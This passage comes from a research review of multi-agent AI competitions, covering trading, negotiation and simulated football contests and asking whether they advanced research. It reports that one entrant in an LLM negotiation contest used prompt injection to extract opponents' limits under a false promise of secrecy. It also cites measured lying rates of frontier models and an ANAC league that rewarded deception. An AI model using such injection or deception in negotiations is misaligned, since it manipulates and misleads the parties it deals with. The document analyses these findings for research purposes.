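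They then spent six months running 2,670 simulated games with different storage charges. Higher charges reduced early ordering, but by much less than the organisers had expected, and raising the annual rate above 200% brought little further benefit. At 320%, agents nearly always lost money and still ordered far too much on day 0. Vorobeychik, Kiekintveld and Wellman (2006), in *Empirical Mechanism Design*, concluded that no reasonable storage charge was likely to have solved the problem.

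The new price formula stopped Deep Maize's version of blocking by making partial deliveries expensive, but an agent called FreeAgent used a different one. It blocked rivals' orders for every part except processors, which made up about half the cost of a computer's parts and which it bought cheaply on day 0 like everyone else. As a result, it later had to buy its other parts at an average of 88% of list price, while its rivals paid between 61% and 71%. It still won the 2004 final, with an average profit of $10.3 million.

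The second- and third-placed agents had a backup plan and placed large orders again the next day. Deep Maize, which had made blocking famous the year before, came fifth with an average loss of $5.1 million. It had piled up processors without enough of the other parts to build computers. In 2003, one agent's blocking had reduced everyone's losses, but in 2004 blocking mainly hurt agents that had planned badly for it.

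John Collins led a larger revision of the game after this tournament. Suppliers now reserved about half of their future capacity for later business, so no agent could easily buy up a whole market. They also gave worse terms to agents that declined too many offers. Collins, Ketter and Sadeh (2010) report in *Pushing the Limits of Rational Agents* that these changes removed the kinds of manipulation that could ruin the game. They are partly judging their own work, although they had several more years of tournaments as evidence.

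Agents could still manipulate prices. Each agent saw only the highest and lowest prices at which computers had sold, so an agent could mislead its rivals about the market by offering a few computers very cheaply. This is much less damaging than the day-0 race, and real traders also have to cope with misleading prices.

### Exchanges, advertising and electricity

*Competitive Benchmarking* (Ketter and Symeonidis, 2012) describes three later games, including a market-design game that began in 2007 and an advertising game that began in 2009. In the market-design game, each entrant runs a stock exchange, sets the rules for matching buyers with sellers, and competes with the other exchanges for traders to increase its profit and market share. In the advertising game, agents decide which search keywords to bid on and how much to offer to have their advertisement appear beside the results.

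The electricity game, Power TAC, had its first trials in 2011 and its official launch in 2012. Each agent is a broker that designs tariffs to attract profitable customers and buys their electricity a day ahead in wholesale auctions. The two tasks constrain each other because a broker that attracts customers with a cheap tariff must then supply them. Teams had last played the travel game in 2006, by which time they understood it well, but the supply-chain, market-design and advertising games were still in use in 2012.

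These games give an entrant a reason to serve its traders or customers well, but only as far as doing so improves its own results. An exchange that matches its traders badly may lose them to a competitor, and a broker with poor tariffs may lose its customers.

### Where cooperation pays

In the travel game, trading entertainment tickets was the most obvious chance for cooperation. An agent with a ticket that none of its clients could use would gain by selling it at any price. However, ATTac-2000 never offered a spare ticket for less than $30, because Stone and colleagues chose to waste the ticket rather than let a competitor make a large profit. Selling at $20 would have added 20 points to ATTac-2000's score and up to 180 to the buyer's, since a ticket could be worth as much as $200 to a client. The sale could therefore have lowered ATTac-2000's ranking even though it raised its score.

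Restraint in the supply-chain game could be costly too. The Michigan team, which entered Deep Maize, held back from aggressive day-0 ordering in the preliminary rounds, partly to avoid encouraging other teams, but they ordered aggressively anyway. In the second seeding round, Deep Maize averaged a profit of $7.5 million, while TacTex averaged $33.0 million. The two agents differed in many other ways, so early ordering may explain only part of this gap, but the results gave other teams little reason to copy Deep Maize's restraint.

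A tit-for-tat player could always see its opponent's last move, but an agent in the supply-chain game saw other agents' actions only through their effects on the markets. The agent couldn't tell during play which rival had placed the huge orders, so it couldn't punish that rival alone. Deep Maize instead blocked all its rivals, and the agents did better without any agreement between them.

A rise in the agents' average profit also doesn't show that social welfare improved. The average covers the six manufacturers but not their simulated customers, who get cheap computers when the manufacturers overproduce. Similarly, in the travel game, the money that agents lost in bidding wars went to the hotels. A bidding war does more harm to the market as a whole when rooms go to the wrong clients or a client is left without one, and detecting this requires checking who received what. In *Trading agents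 competing*, Wellman, Cheng and colleagues (2003) used both profits and allocations to review the first three years of the contest.

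## What have negotiation contests shown?

Bargaining is the clearest mixed-motive test because both sides gain from a deal but prefer different deals. Unlike a TAC agent trading in a market, a negotiating agent faces a partner who can refuse, so it can do well only by offering the other side something.

### A negotiation over two issues

Suppose an employer and a job candidate are negotiating the salary and the number of office days per week. Each side's utility, meaning how much it values a deal, is the sum of its points for the two issues:

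| | High salary | Medium salary | Low salary | 1 office day | 3 office days | 5 office days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 40 | 35 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Employer | 0 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

A side's reservation value is the lowest utility it would accept, which depends on what it could get elsewhere. Here it is 20 for both. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the two sides' gains over their reservation values:

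Nash product = (candidate's utility − 20) × (employer's utility − 20).

Five of the nine possible deals show how these measures differ:

| Deal | Candidate | Employer | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High salary, 5 days | 40 | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| Medium salary, 1 day | 95 | 30 | 125 | 750 |
| Medium salary, 3 days | 65 | 50 | 115 | 1,350 |
| Low salary, 1 day | 60 | 60 | 120 | 1,600 |
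| Low salary, 3 days | 30 | 80 | 110 | 600 |

A high salary with five office days is inefficient, since both sides would gain 20 points by switching to a low salary and one office day. Both gain because the candidate cares more about office days and the employer cares more about salary.

The best deal the candidate could hope for is a medium salary with one office day. This deal also has the highest social welfare, which is the sum of the two sides' points, but it leaves the employer only 10 points above its reservation value. The Nash product is highest for a low salary with one office day, which gives each side a gain of 40. Social welfare does not depend on how the two sides divide the gains, while the Nash product is higher for deals that are both efficient and fairly even.

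### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Researchers at Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University started the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) in 2010. *The first automated negotiating agents competition (ANAC 2010)*, by Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, traces it to their interest in bargaining between people and machines. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2025 Challenges and Results*, by Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2026), reports seven participants in the first year and more than 850 over 16 editions.

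The agents usually follow the alternating-offers protocol. One agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or ends the negotiation. They take turns until they agree or reach a deadline, which was 50 rounds in 2022.

Neither agent knows the other's preferences or strategy, as Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues explain in their analysis of the 2011 contest, *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (2013). In the job example, each side would see only its own row of the points table. If the candidate gave way on salary but kept insisting on one office day, the employer could infer that office days mattered more to the candidate. That would help them find the efficient deal, but the employer could also use it to judge how much to demand in return.

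Agents play a round-robin tournament across a range of negotiation scenarios. According to *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025), ANAC has traditionally graded agents on their average individual utility. Some editions have also used a joint measure. For example, *ChargingBoul* (2025), an entrant's account of the 2022 league, lists social welfare as one of the league's two main measures.

Aydoğan and colleagues say that the 2025 main league evaluated agents on individual utility and "Nash distance", the distance between a deal and the one with the highest Nash product. In the job example, the candidate's favorite deal is √(35² + 30²) ≈ 46 points away. But the final scores they print for the top three agents are averages of each agent's utility in its two roles, so Nash distance seems to have had no effect on those scores.

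### Holding out and giving way

Agent K, from the Nagoya Institute of Technology, won the 2010 contest. Researchers later sorted that year's agents into competitors, which hold out for their own terms; conceders, which give way; and matchers, which respond in kind. *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders* (2016) reports that these researchers found IAMCrazyHaggler, rather than Agent K, to be the most competitive agent.

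The risk of holding out is clearest in a later tournament modelled on ANAC, in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020). Utilities there run from 0 to 1. Three of the simpler agents got these average results:

| Agent | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Sum | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0.496 | 0.240 | 0.735 | 49.6% |
| Conceder | 0.577 | 0.848 | 1.425 | 96.4% |
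| Random counteroffers | 0.440 | 0.957 | 1.398 | 100% |

If a failed negotiation is worth nothing, the hardliner must have got close to its maximum utility in every deal it made. But it made a deal only half the time, and the conceder did better even on individual utility. The random agent shows the weakness of scoring only social welfare. The combined utility of the random agent and its opponents was nearly twice the total for the hardliner and its opponents, although the random agent gave its opponents almost everything and kept less for itself than any other agent.

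A hardliner, like a program that always defects, does well only if enough of its opponents concede. The 2020 researchers designed the agent that won their tournament. They reran the tournament without it because its presence affected the other agents' scores.

Results also depend on the choice of scenarios. *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024) adapted ANAC's 50 scenarios to test a new learning method. In six of them, neither of the two methods it compared reached a deal within 50 rounds. A contest with many scenarios like these would severely test agents that are slow to compromise. The paper also calls ANAC's tasks relatively simple and notes that most entrants, including winners, followed hand-written rules.

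In the 2025 league, the ranking also depended on an agent's role. A "center" agent negotiated with several "edge" agents one after another, and its utility depended on the combination of deals. For example, a job hunter needed only one good offer, while a buyer wanted a certain total quantity from all its sellers. SAC Agent and RUFL tied for first place with 0.399. SAC Agent scored higher as the center (0.733 to 0.714), but RUFL scored higher as an edge agent (0.084 to 0.064). SAC Agent's edge score was the lowest of the top three entries.

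The two winners also treated future deals differently. RUFL searched a tree of possible later deals and weighted them by probability. SAC Agent used reinforcement learning to decide how fast to concede, and treated each negotiation as if no more deals would follow. Aydoğan and colleagues say that ignoring future deals limits performance, but two of the top three agents did so. The number of possible combinations of deals grows exponentially, and many agents that tried to consider them had memory problems.

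### The supply-chain league

ANAC's supply-chain league resembles the TAC game, except that the simulated factories negotiate their contracts with each other. The simulation sets only the contracts at the two ends of the chain, for raw materials and finished goods. An agent bargains with several suppliers or customers at once and pays a penalty if it can't deliver what it promised.

In the simpler "OneShot" track, goods spoil at the end of each day, so agents bargain only over price and quantity. In the "Standard" track, agents can store goods at a cost, negotiate delivery dates, and must coordinate buying with selling. In both tracks, an agent's ranking depends on its own profit.

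Three OneShot entries shared first place in 2025 with scores between 1.0892 and 1.0896, although their designers describe very different strategies. CostAverseAgent was designed mainly to avoid losses, Rchan to estimate market conditions and adjust its targets, and AlmostEqualAgent to share the gains proportionally and reach agreements quickly. Sharing the gains was about as profitable as the other two approaches, at least against that year's entrants.

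For the second year in a row, the winners of both tracks relied more on rules of thumb for this market than on elaborate models of their opponents. Progress may have slowed. In earlier years, every finalist could beat the previous year's winner, but in 2025 the 2024 OneShot winner still scored highest in its track, and only one Standard entry beat that track's 2024 winner.

### Deception and human partners in 2026

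The latest edition ended in Bremen in August 2026. ANAC (2026) lists 107 active teams for the season, 78 of which qualified. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), agents in the main league earned credit for the agreement they reached and for how well they deceived their opponents.

Deception can reduce the total value available to the two sides. In the job example, a candidate might pretend to care mainly about salary, hoping to get something in return for accepting less. But if the employer believes this and offers a high salary with five office days, each side ends up 20 points worse off than with a low salary and one office day. A contest that rewards concealment may still produce useful research on detecting it, but its ranking does not reliably show which agents cooperate well.

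Another league had agents negotiate with people using both offers and written messages. Participants at the 2025 conference had tried this in a pilot of 1,456 negotiations. The first full edition gave separate awards for how well an agent did for itself and how people rated it, according to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026). For 2027, ANAC plans a league in which an agent and a person negotiate as a team against a third party and are scored on their joint result.

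### The MIT contest

Language models let people enter a negotiation contest without writing code. In a competition run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), each entrant wrote a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, and the same model carried out every entrant's prompt. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) cites Axelrod's tournaments as the competition's inspiration.

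The contest had 278 participants. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, for example as landlord and as tenant, for a total of 180,098 negotiations over the two rounds.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organisers instructed the model to ignore anything it had learned about negotiation and follow only the entrant's advice. Entrants practised on different scenarios from those in the final round, and the organisers warned them not to design their agents for the practice scenarios, so the final round was partly a held-out test.

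The organisers scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the value the two sides created together, the impression they left on the other agent, and how few messages they needed. In the two contract negotiations, each side got 500 points if there was no deal and at most 3,500 if there was one.

To study negotiating style, the researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate from 0 to 100 how much each prompt emphasized warmth and how much it emphasized dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and empathetic, and dominance meant being firm and pushing for one's own interests. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with the model's.

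Warmer agents reached more deals in all four exercises. The effects on an agent's own result were more mixed. These figures multiply the published estimates by 50, to compare prompts 50 points apart on one scale with the other held equal:

| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, deals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | no clear effect |
| Chair | +$3 | no clear effect | +$4 |
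| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | no clear effect |

Warm agents usually got slightly less from each deal but earned more overall because they made more deals. In the rental negotiation, the two sides together scored about 5,500 points if they reached a deal and 1,000 if they didn't. An agent rated 50 points higher for warmth raised the joint score by about 520 per negotiation, which implies about 12 more deals per 100 negotiations.

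Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but this was statistically clear in only two of the four exercises. It is also uncertain whether warmth itself made deals less favorable. A warm agent may close difficult deals that a colder agent would lose, and those deals probably have worse terms on average.

The researchers also did not assign warmth at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The two ratings together explained only about 1% or less of the variation in money or points between negotiations. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) proposes controlled experiments that use researchers' ability to set an AI agent's personality precisely.

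Warmer agents made more money in the preliminary round, but among the 157 entrants who competed in both rounds, prompts then became less warm and more dominant on average. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure may explain the shift.

### What the value-creation score measured

The agents' average joint points in the employment negotiation ranged from 2,457 to 3,772. Vaccaro and colleagues' figures suggest that this spread mostly reflects how often agents reached any deal at all, but the researchers see it as evidence that some agents were much better at finding mutually beneficial terms.

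Employment deals were worth about 4,290 joint points, with little variation, and a failure was worth 1,000. The agents' deal rates ranged from 44% to 84%. At those rates, the expected averages are

0.44 × 4,290 + 0.56 × 1,000 ≈ 2,450

0.84 × 4,290 + 0.16 × 1,000 ≈ 3,760.

These nearly match the lowest and highest averages. Once two agents agreed, their identities seem to have made little difference to the joint total. Testing whether agents can find good trade-offs would require scenarios where deals differ more in joint value, or a separate score for completed deals.

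### Tricks that work on language models

Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, used prompt injection, which is text written to make another model depart from its instructions. It asked opponents to reveal the offers they were prepared to make and, according to MIT Sloan, told them to be honest because it would not see their answers. When an opponent later offered worse terms than it had revealed, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?", a line the negotiation writer Chris Voss recommends.

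Opponents rated Inject+Voss very poorly, which lowered its overall ranking. The impression score therefore gave some protection against exploitation, but only because the organisers had chosen to include it. Each negotiation was a one-off, so an opponent couldn't retaliate later for the trick, as a tit-for-tat player would.

The agent that earned the most points in the contract negotiations prepared more thoroughly. It was prompted to work through both sides' priorities, its acceptable price range and its possible strategies before replying, and to hide this reasoning from the other side. The agent also ranked near the top in joint value and received the second-highest ratings from its opponents.

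The ratings came from other language models, so they might not show how people would feel. As a check, a model predicted people's ratings from transcripts of their negotiations. The predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the real ratings, which makes the score informative but far from a substitute for asking people.

### Newer models

The MIT results may not hold for newer, more capable models, which could be harder to trick or better at finding terms. *PieArena* (2026) tested models from late 2025 and concluded that the leading ones negotiate at the level of MBA students. By its measure, the rate of lying was about 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 32% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and much lower for xAI's models.

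*PieArena* compares models chosen by its researchers, but open contests also continue. In the GLEE Competition (2026), held in August, agents and people played bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games for $6,000 in prizes. For comparison, the leaderboard included the organisers' own language-model agents, which couldn't win prizes.

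## Did the competitions advance research?

People who run or enter multi-agent competitions usually claim that the contests produced new methods, improved systems, allowed fair comparisons, and drew people into research. There is good evidence that many people took part and that their programs improved, but it is much harder to show that research would have gone worse without the contests.

### Benefits and hazards

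Stone writes that RoboCup and TAC, besides providing inspiration and deadlines, help researchers test methods in two ways. First, a contest gives everyone the same problem and the same software, so people can compare ideas directly. Second, it leaves behind a pool of programs that other groups built to win. Without these, researchers often write their own opponents, which may be trivial to beat.

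He also lists hazards, along with ways to limit them:

| Hazard | Why it matters | What organisers or teams did |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with winning | Teams may neglect science and keep good methods secret | Offered no prize money; RoboCup also gave awards for scientific contributions |
| Solutions that work only in the contest | Low-level details of the game can decide who wins | Repeated the contest, so that teams copied the details and competed on more general skills |
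| Rising costs | Expensive equipment can become necessary | One RoboCup league had every team use the same robot, but Stone saw no general solution |
| Barriers to entry | Experienced teams may get too far ahead | Changed the rules gradually and shared code |

Some of these remedies conflict. Changing the rules helps newcomers, but Stone also counts steady improvement on an unchanged problem as a benefit. He points to the robot contests of AAAI, an association of AI researchers, which set new tasks every year and so gave no direct way to measure progress. In RoboCup's 2D league, the best studies of progress cover only the years when the organisers did not change the simulator.

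### Did the agents improve?

Average scores are a poor guide to progress in TAC's travel game, since better bidders may simply push up the price of hotel rooms. Wellman and colleagues therefore measured how well the whole market served its 64 clients. For each game, they calculated the assignment of flights, rooms and tickets that would have been best for all the clients together. They ignored what agents paid for rooms and tickets, which doesn't affect the total. The market's efficiency was then

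efficiency = value of the actual trips ÷ value of the best possible trips,

with the cost of flights subtracted from both values.

In 2002, efficiency rose from 67.0% in the qualifying round to 75.7% in the seeding round, 87.7% in the semi-finals and 89.1% in the finals. Teams were improving their agents, but weaker agents were also dropping out, so the rise overstates how much a typical agent improved. Comparing the 2002 finals with the 2001 finals is fairer. Efficiency in the 2001 finals was 85.7%, so it rose by 3.4 percentage points, a statistically significant gain. Agents did not get better at trading entertainment tickets.

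Two other results make this progress look modest. An agent called livingagents, one of the top two in 2001, entered the 2002 contest essentially unchanged. A bug made it miss two games in the finals. Excluding those games, it would have averaged 3,393 points, just behind the winner's 3,413. In addition, after three years of contests, the market still allocated rooms and tickets less efficiently than an equal split would have. Dividing them equally among the eight agents, with each agent then serving its own clients as well as possible, would have given an efficiency of 95.2%. This comparison is a little unfair to the agents, who had to buy flights before they knew which rooms they would get.

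Efficiency is also different from skill, because agents can score higher while the market becomes slightly less efficient. The Michigan team's agent, Walverine, normally bid less for a room than the room was worth to it. In games among eight copies of Walverine, the average score was 3,339 and efficiency was 88.5%. When all eight bid the full value instead, efficiency rose to 89.4% but the average score fell to 3,155. Wellman and colleagues think the agents did improve over the course of the competitions, but they say their indirect measures don't justify definite conclusions.

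In simulated football, researchers can measure progress more directly by having old programs play new ones. Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt, in *Progress in RoboCup Revisited*, did this with the top four 2D teams of each year from 2010 to 2015. Each of the 24 programs played every other at least 50 times, for a total of more than 17,000 matches. Gabel had already helped to replay the top teams of 2003 to 2007, another period when the simulator stayed the same. This table gives the share of points that each year's teams won against the previous year's, so 50% means no progress:

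| 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 84% | 73% | 58% | 66% | 56% | 56% | 66% | 50% |

The teams improved between 2003 and 2007 and again between 2010 and 2014, but progress slowed. In the first period, the average number of goals scored more than tripled, and the number conceded fell by a factor of more than eight. In the second, goals scored rose by a factor of 1.8 and goals conceded fell by a factor of 2.6. The 2015 teams took about 80% of the points against the 2010 teams. Gabel and colleagues think the later teams had less room to improve because they started from a higher level.

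Gabel and colleagues also found no sign that teams were learning only how to beat the latest champions. If they had been, old programs should eventually have started doing better again, as newer teams stopped preparing for them. Three years after its release, a typical program won only about 60% as many points as it had won against teams from its own year. This is good evidence against one kind of narrow tuning, but it doesn't rule out a weakness in the simulator that every team had learned to exploit. The replays also measured only results, so they don't show whether teamwork improved.

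A more recent contest reported a much larger gain. Neural MMO is a simulated world in which 128 agents look for food, fight and trade. Each agent receives a task, such as reaching a place or obtaining an item, and its designers' score is the percentage of tasks that their agents complete. Choe, Suárez and colleagues (2025), in *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, report that the top entry scored four times as much as the baseline, a working agent that the organisers gave to everyone:

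| | Top entry | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round: all agents run the same program | 17.09% | 5.98% | 2.9 |
| Final: nine programs share each world | 25.21% | 6.39% | 3.9 |

The two rounds differ mainly in which agents competed. In the first round, a strong program had to compete with 127 copies of itself. In the final it ran 14 agents, and most of the others ran weaker programs. The fourfold gain is therefore partly a result of weaker opponents. Some of it may also come from extra training, since the original baseline trained for 10 million steps, while the top five entries trained for 15 to 22 million when the organisers reran them for eight hours on faster hardware. The first-round ratio of 2.9 is still a large improvement, although even the best entry failed about three-quarters of its tasks in the final.

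### What a win says about a method

A win is evidence only about the whole agent, so Stone recommends taking one agent, switching a single technique on and off, and playing both versions against the same opponents. Old competition entries are useful opponents because they are strong and the researcher didn't design them. Ketter and Symeonidis say that TAC organisers routinely encouraged teams to release their agents after each year's contest so that everyone could run experiments with them.

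The Neural MMO results show why such experiments are necessary. After extra games, the organisers declared a tie between two entries, which had completed 25.21% and 24.88% of their tasks. Both teams had tried an optional reward for exploring the world. One found that it noticeably helped its agents learn, while the other found it not very useful and dropped it. Only the team that dropped the reward gave its agents a memory of earlier observations. Both teams may be right about the reward, because their networks and training settings differed. But someone who copied either winner could not tell which of its choices mattered.

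The fourth-place entry had a coding error that rewarded agents for dying. Its designer thought the effect seemed beneficial, and the entry finished well above the baseline. A high rank is therefore not enough reason to recommend an entry's techniques.

One of the winning teams made a comparison closer to what Stone recommends. It trained its modified network and the baseline network in the same way, and reports that the modified one did significantly better. But the team had changed several things at once, including how it scaled the inputs and which actions the agents could take, so the comparison shows that the changes helped as a set but not which of them made the difference.

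### Ideas that outlived a contest

Stone says competitions played an important role in his research, and cites two methods. Layered learning, which he developed for RoboCup, trains an agent on one skill at a time and uses each skill in learning the next. A player might first learn to intercept the ball, then use that skill in learning which passes are likely to succeed. The other method came from the travel game, where his team's 2001 agent predicted the probability of each of a range of hotel prices instead of predicting a single price. This method is useful in any set of simultaneous auctions where the value of one purchase depends on winning another.

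Stone is a reliable source on where his own ideas came from, but the best first-hand evidence on whether such ideas were useful outside the contest comes from a team of robot builders. In *Participating in Autonomous Robot Competitions*, Lauer and Riedmiller look back on six years with the Brainstormers Tribots, who won RoboCup's league for mid-sized wheeled robots in 2006 and 2007. They developed learning methods that let a robot teach itself to intercept and dribble a ball, and they report that the techniques also worked for steering a self-driving car and scheduling jobs among several agents.

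They also acknowledge that their kicking devices, attacking strategy and passing were of interest only within robot football. Many other developments, including some of their own, went unpublished because teams were too busy preparing for tournaments. When teams did submit papers, reviewers often rejected them for lacking theory.

A fault in TAC also led to a method for studying the contest's rules. The Michigan researchers' simulations of different storage charges were an early example of empirical mechanism design, which tests how agents are likely to respond to a change of rules.

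The best-known commercial example is Kiva Systems, whose robots carried shelves of goods to warehouse workers. Amazon bought the company in 2012. Two of its three founders had contest experience. Peter Wurman had helped lead the first TAC, and Raffaello D'Andrea had led Cornell's champion RoboCup teams. The third, Mick Mountz, had the original idea after working at Webvan, an online grocer that failed. RoboCup probably gave D'Andrea useful practice in controlling groups of fast robots. But the company's history doesn't show that its product came from a contest, or that the company would have failed without the contests.

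### Were the comparisons fair?

Contests make some failures visible that researchers might otherwise leave out of a paper. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) considers this an advantage. When a robot falls over in public, for example, other people can ask why.

Fairness also depends on the tournament format and on how much luck affects the result. It is practical to test for these effects only when the competitors are programs. Gabel and colleagues replayed each 2D final from 2010 to 2015 a hundred times and found that only the 2010 title had gone to the weaker team. In *RoboCup Simulation Leagues*, Budden, Wang and colleagues (2015) simulated several formats and identified the one that ranked teams closest to their true order in the time available.

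For Neural MMO, the organisers read the source code of the top five entries and retrained each from scratch, which is a much stronger check than running the submitted agents again. Four kept their original ranks. The fifth did not quite match its earlier result, which the organisers attributed to chance variation in training. But the organisers lost 90% of the computing and technical support that a sponsor had promised, and had to rewrite their evaluation during the contest.

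Anderson and colleagues are more critical of who sets the rules. RoboCup teams have a large influence on them, and a team that has invested in a specialised solution has good reason to keep it legal. Their example is the league for small wheeled robots, where success depended heavily on fast drives, devices that chip the ball into the air, and spinning bars that hold it against the robot. They argue that such hardware was easier to develop than good AI and drew attention away from AI. They had a stake in the argument because they helped run a rival contest, HuroCup, which adds up one robot's scores over many events. Their concern is still reasonable whenever established entrants help write the rules.

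Money gave some teams a further advantage. Attending two events in 2007 cost Lauer and Riedmiller's team about 30,000 euros, and parts and other supplies cost at least another 10,000, although the team built no new robots that year. A Bremen team called B-Smart reached the quarter-finals in the small league three years running, but disbanded in 2010. According to Tim Laue, one of its members, they had realised they couldn't build robots as good as those of the top teams. Another reason was the success of B-Human, in a league where every team used the same robot.

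### Did they draw people in?

By 2012, TAC had attracted more than 350 entries, and more than 30 research teams had taken part regularly. Ketter and Symeonidis add that only teams with strong programming skills could compete, which kept out people from fields such as economics. That is a serious limitation for a contest about markets. The MIT negotiation contest later avoided this problem by accepting written prompts as entries.

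The number of people who sign up can also overstate how many make a serious attempt. The 2023 Neural MMO contest had more than 200 participants, but the organisers found only nine programs substantially better than the baseline they provided.

In simulated football, newcomers faced a growing gap. The two strongest teams of 2003 to 2007 took about half of the points in the replays of that period, while the two strongest of 2010 to 2015 took 68%. When Gabel and colleagues had the top four teams play those ranked fifth to eighth, the top four took 89% of the points.

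Sharing code may have helped new teams enter the RoboCup 3D simulation league, but it did not quickly make them competitive with the champion. MacAlpine and Stone (2016), in *UT Austin Villa RoboCup 3D Simulation Base Code Release*, published a version of their 2015 champion as a starting point for new teams, but removed features such as its high-level strategy. MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *UT Austin Villa*, report that their team won all 23 of its games the following year, scoring 171 goals and conceding none.

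### What might have happened without the contests

None of these studies compares a contest with another use of the same time and money. Many entrants already worked on robots, learning or markets, and would probably have continued without a contest. A convincing test would compare the later work of similar research groups that did and did not enter a contest.

Lauer and Riedmiller's account illustrates the trade-off for one group. They wanted a robot for experiments in reinforcement learning. To compete, they first needed reliable vision, a way for the robot to locate itself, and a lot of software, so they waited three years to begin the experiments. Their work on vision and positioning led to publications in areas they might otherwise never have entered. But in 2005 they skipped the world championship, partly to have time for research outside football. The contest clearly changed what they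 studied, but they may or may not have learned more as a result.

Most of the favorable accounts also come from people with a stake in the contests. Stone was both an organiser and a winner, Wellman led TAC and entered agents in it, and the winners of the Neural MMO contest co-wrote its results paper. *The 2001 Trading Agent Competition* (Wellman, Greenwald and colleagues), written by two of the contest's founders and two entrants, claimed "substantial progress over the prior year". The later study of market efficiency did not cover 2000, so it couldn't test that claim. People who entered once, did badly and moved on are much less likely to have written about it. The football replays are more trustworthy in this respect because anyone with the old programs can rerun the matches.

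Some of the most impressive multi-agent systems came from company laboratories. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II. In 2022, Meta's Cicero placed in the top tenth of regular players in an online league for Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private. Both systems achieved these results against people, and neither came out of an open contest between research teams' programs. This shows that such contests aren't necessary for major progress. The two systems are weaker evidence about whether contests help, since few university groups could have paid for either project. AlphaStar also learned by playing in an internal league of its own versions, which was in effect a private competition.

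A stronger objection is that contests can draw effort away from cooperation when it doesn't help anyone win. Lauer and Riedmiller's robots could pass the ball, but passing played little part in their tournaments because precise chip kicks and fast dribbling were more useful. In Neural MMO, agents could give one another items and gold. Both winning teams disabled those actions, and one explained that they didn't help in a contest that didn't count teamwork.

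## How did competitions reward narrow tuning?

Narrow tuning means fitting an entry to one contest's rules, scoring or opponents, so that its success does not carry over to other settings. Every entrant adapts to the contest to some extent, and much of this is ordinary engineering. The tuning is narrow if the advantage disappears when the organisers change a detail that shouldn't matter much. Entrants have tuned their programs to four parts of a contest, and each needs a different check:

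| Part of the contest | Example of narrow tuning | How organisers can check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A robot walks well only on the contest's own floor | Change the conditions without warning |
| Known opponents | A team has a special plan for one rival | Hide the opponents' names |
| Scoring rule | A robot reports the same find repeatedly because each report earns points | Score the same games in another way |
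| Public leaderboard | A team keeps whichever of its many attempts scored best | Retest the entry on hidden tasks |

### Tuning to the environment

A program may do well in a simulator because it relies on details that its designers never thought about, such as the usual amount of error in what a player sees. One way to test for this is to change the conditions and see how much worse the program does.

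In the 1998 RoboCup session, Kaminka changed the number of working players. Each of the 13 teams played four halves against AT Humboldt '97, the previous year's champion. In the first half, both sides had all their players. In the second, the organisers disabled one randomly chosen player other than the goalkeeper. In the third, they also disabled the player the opponents' representative considered most valuable, and in the fourth, they disabled the goalkeeper too. Disabled players stayed on the pitch but couldn't move or communicate. The teams heard about the session only three days in advance and didn't know the details until it began, so they had little chance to prepare.

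Kaminka estimated how quickly each team's goal difference fell as it lost players. CAT Finland, which had finished mid-table in the main competition, lost only about 0.4 goals per missing player. The champion, CMUnited-98, lost about 1.5 and came ninth of the 13. Its players correctly recognised which teammates were out of action, but this didn't seem to help them.

The rankings were not statistically significant, since each team played only one half under each condition. Kaminka also compared every later half with the team's own first half, which put teams at a disadvantage if they happened to win the first half by a large margin. Darwin United improved by about 0.9 goals per missing player, which may well have been chance. Kaminka suggested playing each condition 40 times, but warned that even this might not be enough.

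In later sessions, the organisers changed the simulator itself. Stone, Asada and colleagues (2000) report in *RoboCup-2000* that in 1999 and again in 2000, the organisers altered the average error in what players saw. In 2000 they also changed how far a player's movements differed from its commands, which surprised the teams.

*Performance Competitions as Research Infrastructure* (2003), by Kaminka and other researchers, covers three years of such evaluations and 30 teams. It reports a clear trade-off between performance and robustness. Teams that played better under normal conditions tended to cope less well with changes. Teams were also so specialised that they couldn't handle changes that should have helped them. From year to year, they improved more in performance than in robustness, although RoboCup's organisers had emphasised robustness as a key challenge.

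The best evidence of narrow tuning is that teams had trouble with changes that should have helped them. If a team's players suddenly see more accurately, it should play at least as well as before, unless its program depends on the old error. For example, a player that usually underestimates distances might have learned to kick a little too hard, and would overshoot once its estimates became accurate. Doing badly with ten players is weaker evidence, because the team may simply find football harder with ten.

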